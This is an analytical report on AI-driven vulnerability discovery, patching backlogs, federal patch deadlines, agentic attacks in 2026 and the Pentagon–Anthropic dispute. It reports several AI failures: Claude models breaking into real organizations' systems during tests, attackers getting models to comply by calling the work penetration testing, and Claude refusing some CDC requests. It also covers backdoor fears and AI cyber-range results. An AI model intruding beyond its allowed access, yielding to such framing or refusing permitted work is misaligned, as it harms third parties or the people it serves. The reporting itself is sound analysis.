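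By then, the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22 were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, they would have fixed only 39% of them. Some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates, and some patches are missing from the count, but the 90-day window clearly explains only part of the shortfall. Maintainers had responded to 71% of all the reports, so overload is a better explanation than neglect. Maintainers also leave some flaws unpatched because an attacker could not realistically reach the faulty code.

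Garrity's count is much harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixed flaws at 217, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It comes from the ledger of hashes, which seems to lag well behind the dashboard, where the number of patched flaws had risen by 208 since late August. Garrity also describes all 37,966 findings as reported, when maintainers had received only 5,087. He is right that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, but comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes the problem look far worse than it is.

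VulnCheck also attributes 442 published CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two of them. Garrity treats this as a sign that the findings were underwhelming, and perhaps many were. But the number of attacks would also be low if defenders had fixed dangerous flaws before anyone exploited them.

All of these numbers leave out the far more numerous flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total comes from 33 partner reports, fewer than half of which included the number of flaws the partner had patched. Outsiders therefore cannot compare repair with discovery for the largest part of the program.

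Companies may patch flaws faster than volunteers do. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed to the fact that these customers were fixing their own code and did not have to persuade a stranger to do it. Many of those flaws may have been minor, but the explanation makes sense, because a company that owns the code, employs the programmers and runs the servers can carry out every step itself.

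### Thirty days or thirty hours

Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's chief information officer in 2025 and now chief information officer at the quantum computing company IonQ, thought the government's patching deadlines had become far too long. The rules allowed 30 days to patch a flaw, or 15 if it was critical. "You don't have time like that anymore," she said at the same Qualys conference as the CIA's Dan Richard, according to Defense One's *AI-powered cyber effects are 'moving so fast, it’s scary'* (2026).

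Her reason was that a tool could now find every vulnerability on a platform in seconds. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and nobody knows how many flaws it missed. Her reason is also an odd argument against these deadlines, because a deadline for fixing known flaws cannot protect an agency from a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

Sumedh Thakar, the chief executive of Qualys, said attackers could use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw as soon as the patch came out: "Your 30 days has become 30 hours, or three hours." Qualys sells software that installs patches automatically, and Defense One quotes no data to support his numbers. But Mythos Preview has written exploits from published fixes, which supports his general point.

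Suppose an exploit is ready 30 hours after a patch comes out. An agency that takes 30 days to install the patch is exposed for almost 29 days. A 15-day deadline cuts the exposure to almost 14 days, and a three-day deadline cuts it to 42 hours. If the exploit takes only three hours, exposure grows by about 4% under the 30-day deadline and by about 64%, to 69 hours, under the three-day deadline. Attackers therefore gain little from working faster when the defender is slow. These are worst cases, since they assume that the agency waits until the deadline and that someone wants to attack it.

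Arrington's figures match *BOD 19-02*, a 2019 rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks. The rule gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. It was narrower than she implied, because it covered only systems reachable over the internet, and the deadlines ran from when CISA's scanners first detected the flaw on an agency's system, which could be well after the patch came out. It also exempted national security systems and certain Pentagon and intelligence agency systems, so it did not set the deadline for much of what Arrington had managed or what Richard's agency runs.

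The problem Arrington described predates Mythos, and deadlines were already shrinking. A 2015 directive allowed 30 days to fix critical flaws, and CISA halved that in 2019, explaining that attackers were exploiting new flaws faster and faster.

### The new federal rule

CISA replaced the rule on June 10, less than four weeks after Arrington spoke. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason, since attackers' use of it may leave defenders even less time between a patch and an exploit. The deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the machine.

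Under CISA's directive, agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous combinations and up to 60 days for others, while some flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. When CISA tried the new categories on one large civilian agency, only 1% of cases needed fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026).

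CISA agreed with Arrington about the worst flaws but disagreed about most of the others. The evidence on attacks supports CISA's position. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted about 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Some attacks go unnoticed, but even if the real number were five times higher, more than nine in ten flaws would have led to no attack. An agency that rushed to fix every flaw equally would spend most of its effort on flaws nobody was exploiting.

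Mythos-class models strain this approach in two ways. First, CISA can list a flaw as exploited only after someone has noticed an attack, so asking whether a flaw has been exploited is less useful when the first attacks come within hours. The other three questions do not depend on past attacks. Second, the directive sorts flaws one at a time, but one of Mythos Preview's most worrying skills is chaining them together. A flaw on an internal machine may look safe to leave until the next upgrade, but an attacker who has already broken into a public machine could use it as the second step.

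CISA's Chris Butera, asked why the shortest deadline was not 24 hours, said three days was fast and agencies would be able to meet it. However, for flaws on the exploited list, the accompanying guidance advises agencies to collect evidence and apply critical patches within 24 hours of the listing, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. The guidance also advises them to finish a report within 72 hours on whether anyone had already broken in. The report matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who broke in before it was applied.

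Agencies have until December 7 to adopt the new timelines, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services, set the same deadline for its suppliers to follow matching rules. Like its predecessor, the directive exempts national security systems and certain Pentagon and intelligence systems. It also offers little help with flaws that have no patch, such as the thousands that open-source maintainers have yet to fix.

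### Automatic patching

Thakar proposed meeting the shrinking deadline with "autonomous remediation", in which software installs patches without a person approving each one. He said customers had to get over their fear of it.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports Sutton on the need for speed. It warns that if defenders keep working mainly at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can develop and deploy patches. But it also finds that the strongest results for AI-assisted repair still come from pilots and controlled settings. Few organizations have shown that they can safely reach Sutton's goal of minutes or seconds across a large network.

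The fear of automatic updates that Thakar wants customers to get over is reasonable, because a faulty update that reaches every machine within minutes can break them all. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals.

More patches mean more chances that one will cause a serious failure. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, by Qualys's count. Suppose each fix has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious failure at a particular bank. With 60 fixes in a month, the chance of at least one failure is about 6%. With 1,200, it is about 70%. The real numbers will differ because companies bundle their fixes and failures are not independent. But a bank that could once tolerate a small failure rate per fix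 may no longer be able to.

Rushing patches may also make them fail more often. Yuval Itzchakov, technology chief of a company that sells automated attack testing, told The Business Times that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change parts that everything else depends on, such as the operating system's kernel.

### The autumn outages

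In November a series of outages hit airlines, banks and workplaces, and many people blamed the patches. The Wall Street Journal made the strongest version of this claim in a report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It said the outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies were "driven by patches" for flaws that AI had found. The report is about the dismissal of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and gives no evidence that patches caused any particular outage.

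The Business Times is more cautious, calling the causes of the outages unclear but citing security experts and US officials to say that patching was likely a major factor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that there was so far no indication that the outages were related. Both officials could be right, since many companies installing many patches could suffer separate failures in the same month.

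The causes that the organizations themselves gave are a better test, and they fit the theory poorly. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* collects several of them:

- Microsoft's email and chat services failed after a network change exposed a defect in a fix that the company had begun installing over the summer.
- A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the country for more than four hours.
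- JPMorgan Chase blamed delayed transactions on a software bug.
- Apple blamed an internal update.

United Airlines, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had disruptions. The article doesn't give a cause, but the companies and authorities found no evidence of a cyberattack.

Only Microsoft's explanation mentions a fix, and that fix was months old, not an emergency patch from the same week. The article does not identify it as a security fix, let alone one for a flaw that AI had found. Apple's update and JPMorgan's bug may have involved patching, but neither explanation establishes it. The best direct evidence comes from the banks, where executives said they were rushing to deal with patches after an outage had disrupted online services. A source at one major bank described a wave of recent patches and a lot of work still to do. These accounts show that the banks were under pressure,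 but they show less clearly what had failed.

The surge in patches quite likely caused some of these outages, because so many changes at once would be expected to cause some, but this has not been established for any of the best-known ones. Officials also had a reason to favor this explanation, since blaming outages on careful repairs sounds better than blaming them on neglect, and Democrats were already complaining that the administration had been slow to explain what was happening.

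Automatic patching could still be the right choice even if patches caused every outage. A four-hour outage is costly, but the company can usually reverse the update that caused it, whereas nobody can take back stolen records. A better response to outages is to install patches quickly on a few machines, watch them, and then continue to the rest, with a tested way to undo the change. That takes longer than Thakar's three hours but can easily fit within CISA's three days. Under the directive, agencies may also gain time by taking a machine off the public internet, which can change its deadline.

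Patching is riskier for a hospital or water plant. It may have only one machine of a given kind, so staff can't test the patch on another one first, and a failed update could interrupt treatment or the water supply.

### Anthropic's change of emphasis

Project Glasswing's partners had found many flaws, Anthropic (2026) wrote in October, "but we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It wrote this while launching the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a long-term effort that begins with critical infrastructure and open-source software.

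The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program offers Anthropic's models, engineers and threat research to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists 11 partner companies, including Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialize in industrial systems, and Rockwell Automation, which makes them. Anthropic had also offered models and technical help to more than half of the US states. Sending engineers is a sensible response to the installation problem, because someone who knows the plant has to decide when a pump controller can go offline. Anthropic wrote that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", and it is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works.

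The other new program, OSS Scanner, offers open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Each report includes a demonstration of the flaw and suggested ways to patch it. Projects must opt in. No outside firm reviews the reports first, so projects get them sooner, but some will be wrong. In the long run, Anthropic wants to automate most of the checking and patching.

Skipping the review shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the work to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers decided that 19 of the 34 published scanner reports did not describe vulnerabilities. That is far worse than the 94.2% that outside firms judged real in Anthropic's main program, though curl is unusually well searched and some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs worth fixing. A maintainer who has to read two reports to find one vulnerability may still save time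 if the suggested patch is good enough to use. If it is not, the scanner will add to the backlog that led maintainers to ask Anthropic in May to slow down.

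## Whether basic security measures still stop attackers

At the Rubrik breakfast on May 14, two speakers disagreed about how much protections other than patching were worth. MeriTalk quotes Nick Polk, of the White House budget office, as saying that attackers first have to get into a network, so "strong identity still is really critical". Travis Rosiek, of Rubrik, which sells products for recovering from attacks, announced "the end of the compliance era". He said an organization could follow every security rule and install every patch, and "it's not going to make a difference". He wanted organizations to put more effort into recovery.

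The two speakers seem to have had different attacks in mind. No patch exists for a zero-day, so Rosiek is right that a fully patched machine can be breached. Polk is right about an attacker who has stolen a password, because a second identity check can make the password useless. But identity checks do not help when a flaw lets outsiders in without logging in. In late October, governments and companies hurried to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws of this kind in a programming language vital to 70% of websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Even then, an attacker who takes over a web server often still has to get from there to something valuable, and Rosiek's claim does not account for anything that might stop them on the way.

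### What each measure does

Identity checks work mainly at the point of entry, but they also matter later in an attack, each time an intruder tries to log in to another machine. A password alone is weak proof of identity because people reuse passwords and thieves sell them. Multifactor authentication adds a second check, such as a code from a phone. A fake login page can trick someone into entering both the password and the code, so security agencies recommend passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that stay on the user's device and work only with the genuine site.

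Network separation limits how far an intruder can go. If the computers in a sales office cannot connect to the payroll database, an attacker who takes over one of them has to find another route. Organizations can also give each account only the access its user needs, which makes a stolen account less useful.

Logging records what happens on a network so that people or software can notice an intruder. It cannot stop the intruder by itself, so it helps only if somebody responds in time. For recovery, a company can use good backups to restore data that an attacker has deleted or locked, but backups cannot undo a theft. This is a large gap in Rosiek's remedy, since many attackers only want to copy the data.

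No single measure is enough, according to CISA advice summarized in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). If identity checks, separation and monitoring each stopped 80% of the attacks that reached them, 8 in every 1,000 attacks would get past all three. If AI let attackers try ten times as often, 80 would get through instead of 8, even if the attacks were no more sophisticated. The real figures are probably worse, because the measures are not independent. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account may get past all three.

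### AISI's hardened network

After testing Mythos Preview in the spring, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then spent five months building a harder cyber range called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that one solved it on its first attempt.

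Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines monitors them for attacks. AISI deliberately built a way through its earlier ranges, but not into this one. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance.

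In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports the results that AISI published on December 1. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's results, because if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

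The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, most of them listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automatic protection, but no security team to respond to alarms. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. But it also had none of the forgotten old equipment that makes many real networks easier to attack.

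A setup error in the test matters most for the dispute between Polk and Rosiek. It let the models reach internal systems from the start, as if they had already broken in, though they still had no login credentials. The test therefore skipped much of the process of getting into the network, which is the stage Polk was talking about. But the test is good evidence that identity checks and separation inside a network may not hold if nobody is watching.

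The test is weaker evidence for Rosiek's claim about fully patched organizations, because the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. It doesn't show whether newer patches would have helped. They might not have, since the models did original security research and devised new techniques.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But given the security practices his agency commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. That seems reasonable, because many companies have weaker defenses than Zero Energy had.

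### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attackers mostly used much simpler methods. On November 24 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that direct AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Many of these, including ARTEX and Cairn, began as tools for penetration testing, in which an organization has someone attack its systems to find weak points. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

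Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers looked for default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs. According to CyberScoop, the NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Patching would have made little difference, as Rosiek said, but only because the attackers used neither new flaws nor known ones that owners had failed to patch. Polk's advice about identity would have stopped many of the attacks.

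American agencies gave a similar account. CISA said on November 30 that it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations, but did not say how many. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency as saying that agentic AI frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the flaws they target.

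The FBI had described ARTEX in more detail on November 13. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the tool let people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. This partly bears out Rosiek's forecast that AI would give untrained people the tools of a nation state, although they became more dangerous mostly by using ordinary methods very quickly.

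On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, with limited human involvement. By then intruders had broken into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database that police forces use to share information, and systems at the Agriculture Department. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China, using ARTEX. US agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it. The extent of the break-ins is still unclear, so they are poor evidence of which defenses failed.

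The NCSC's annual review covers a longer period, the year to the end of August. Of the 1,831 reports it received, 337 needed its support. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organizations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote access services. That figure is only partly reassuring, because an attack on a public-facing application could use a zero-day. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, reports a more useful finding. None of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, and even hackers linked to states often used flaws that already had patches. However, investigators can only study attacks that somebody noticed, and victims are less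 likely to notice a new kind of attack than a familiar one.

### Why the rise does not point to Mythos

Companies in Japan reported 830 data breaches from unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. They had reported 303 in all of September, according to Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026). The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52.

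These are reports, though, and one attack can lead to many. A ransomware attack on IDC Frontier, a Japanese cloud provider, disabled services for 495 companies and local authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. An outage is not always a data breach, but when intruders steal data from a shared provider, many of its customers may each have to file a report. Companies may also discover and report a breach long after it happened.

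A separate count shows a much smaller rise. MM Research Institute, a Tokyo market research firm, counted 454 leaks caused by cyberattacks from January to September and 485 by October 13, according to *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026). That is about 1.7 a day before October and 2.4 a day in early October, an increase of roughly 40%. The firm's count may lag behind the official one, but together they suggest that the number of separate attacks rose less than fivefold.

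Nobody has established how many of the Japanese attacks used AI, though officials and experts think many did. They have not named the models. Experts quoted in An ninh Thủ đô's *Nhật Bản báo động làn sóng rò rỉ dữ liệu* (2026) attribute most of the breaches to known flaws, bad configuration and weak access controls. Tetsutaro Uehara, a security researcher at Ritsumeikan University, adds that attackers were taking large amounts of data straight from public websites and services instead of getting deep into company networks. Separating the internal network does little against that, and storing less data helps more. After a breach that may have exposed 6.6 million records, one car-sharing company decided to delete images of driving licenses as soon as it had checked them, instead of keeping them for up to seven years after customers left.

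ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to models from other providers. The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found that Chinese models were the most common. DeepSeek's cheap Flash models dominated, partly because they showed no visible resistance when attackers described the work as penetration testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers may also have used leading American models. Amazon found a group that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

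The timing also fits causes other than Mythos. The rise in Britain began about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it coincided with the spread of free attack tools. In May 2025, almost a year before the announcement, the NCSC had already forecast that AI would increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems by 2027. Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to turn flaws into exploits, but the autumn's attackers mostly did not need that ability, because a cheap model that could try thousands of passwords and find a badly configured server was enough.

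### Claude in real companies' systems

Anthropic accidentally produced some evidence about ordinary defenses. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth in September.

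The models in the first three cases were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic said "basic techniques" had been enough to break in, because the organizations had weaknesses such as poor passwords, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The earliest activity dated from April, and Anthropic began notifying the organizations on July 27. Two of the three did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and it had not yet reached the third.

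The cases cannot show how often ordinary defenses fail, because Anthropic was looking for successful break-ins and the model probably never tried to attack a real organization in most of the 141,006 runs. The account also comes from Anthropic itself, though the company said in September that it had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AISI reported a separate incident from its testing of Mythos 5 and credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, according to ICAEW, a British accountancy body.

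### Time to respond

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it attacked Zero Energy, a hardened network with no security team, even though it had outperformed both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in earlier tests. These failures are among the best evidence that strong defenses still work. If Mythos Preview is no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at this kind of attack, as the earlier tests suggest, Rosiek was wrong about the model he was discussing in May. By the end of the year, however, some models could defeat the same defenses.

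*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is more reassuring about one of those models, reporting that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may not conflict with AISI's result, since AISI's setup error gave the model a better start and the two organizations may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% against 51%. Attack frameworks are also weak at avoiding detection, because they favor speed over stealth. The NCSC therefore recommends planting fake passwords and files that no legitimate user would touch, so that an agent sets off an alarm when it tries them.

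An alert helps only if someone responds in time. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour. An hour is fast enough to stop an attack that needs three hours to gain privileged access, but not one that steals data within minutes. Elastic, which sells security software, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. CISA advises organizations to decide in advance who is allowed to shut systems down, which takes little effort and could save much of that hour.

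Backups also need protection. The FBI's November alert describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 other customers' systems or accounts. An organization that follows Rosiek's advice but leaves its backups accessible to intruders may lose them along with the rest of its data.

AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The outside start should test Polk's claim that strong identity checks can keep a capable model out. Testing Rosiek's claim would also require up-to-date patches and a security team that responds to alarms, which Zero Energy did not have.

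## Federal use of Mythos during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When Lyons praised models like Mythos in May, his department was using Mythos Preview to look for flaws while removing Anthropic's products from its systems. In March it had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military technology.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

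American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) include a Top Secret clearance that the Pentagon gave Anthropic after 18 months of vetting and a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million, both while these limits were in force.

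In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed AI made kinds of surveillance possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing rules. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

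The Pentagon mainly objected to a company adding its own limits on the military to those already set by law. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception. The objection is reasonable even for someone who shares Anthropic's worries, because a commander who has to call a supplier in the middle of an operation is not fully in command. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

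On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. In a four-page memo supporting it, Michael warned that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. Two days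 after signing the memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban and the first designation on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic could not do what Michael feared, because it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public,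 which violates the First Amendment. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. The law in this case also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read that phrase to mean arrange, operate or control, so the supplier's motives do not matter, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

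Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he and his colleague had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

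The courts disagreed partly because they were considering different dangers. Lin mostly considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was already running, while Katsas was concerned with what the company trains into a model before delivering it. Models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and a refusal is much easier to notice than a hidden backdoor. The danger Katsas described is a good reason to test Claude thoroughly or buy another product, but a weaker reason to blacklist the company.

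On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By November 20 the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought it probably would, because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

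Both rulings stand unless the full court steps in. The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it in their work for other customers.

### Mythos at the Pentagon and the NSA

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 12 days after Lin suspended the ban. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access, and it later gave access to government partners. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the model. Lin cites news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had the model. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

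The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so one of the department's agencies was using a model from a company that the department's leaders had called hostile. The NSA was still working with Anthropic in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

In the same May 12 remarks about patching with Mythos, Michael also said the department would remove Anthropic's products in the coming months, according to OODA Loop's news brief *Pentagon deploys Anthropic’s Mythos to patch cyber gaps while planning to ditch firm*. The Pentagon's original order, from March 5, had allowed 180 days for the removal, or until about September 1. The department was apparently still removing the products when the appeals court ruled on September 25.

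### Flaws in classified systems

In June a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive, classified government systems within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, explains that intelligence agencies had run the model against their own systems in a red-team exercise to test their defenses. Some retellings wrongly made this sound like a break-in from outside. The official did not say that the model had exploited any of the flaws within those hours.

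One unnamed official's remark is not enough to show how serious the flaws were or whether an older model would have found them too. Agencies usually keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so an outside attacker would first have to get in, which the agencies' own testers may not have had to do.

The test is more informative about the government's trust in the model. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic's technology could contain backdoors. By June, intelligence agencies had used the company's best hacking model on some of the systems where a backdoor would do the most harm. They may have taken precautions, such as running it on isolated machines, but it would have been strange to choose this model if they seriously suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

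### Civilian agencies and CISA

Many civilian agencies had just dropped Anthropic's products when Mythos Preview appeared. After Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on a shared AI service for agencies. The Treasury stopped using them, and the Department of Homeland Security told its technicians to block all staff from Anthropic's tools. Lin's March ruling lifted the ban, but each agency still had to decide whether it was safe to return to a company the president had denounced.

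The White House seemed to want agencies to use Mythos. In April the Office of Management and Budget, where Nick Polk works, was reportedly setting up protocols for that use, and administration officials pressed for wider access so that agencies could test their own networks. Yet in June, two months after the announcement, agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction on how to get and use the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

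Cloud services for federal agencies also generally need approval through FedRAMP, which can take a long time. Before the dispute, in June 2025, Claude received approval at FedRAMP's highest level, which covers the most sensitive unclassified work. This showed that Anthropic could meet the government's standards, but the reviewers had not seen Mythos Preview, which was announced ten months later. Faster approval would help, but an agency would still need instructions on how to use the model and enough staff to fix what it found.

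One way around these problems was to let a single agency do the scanning for the rest. Kelley (2026) reports in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that in June officials considered having CISA use the model to search federal agencies' networks for unknown flaws. This was sensible because CISA already scans agencies' internet-facing systems and sets their deadlines for repairs. But CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which had blocked Anthropic's tools in March.

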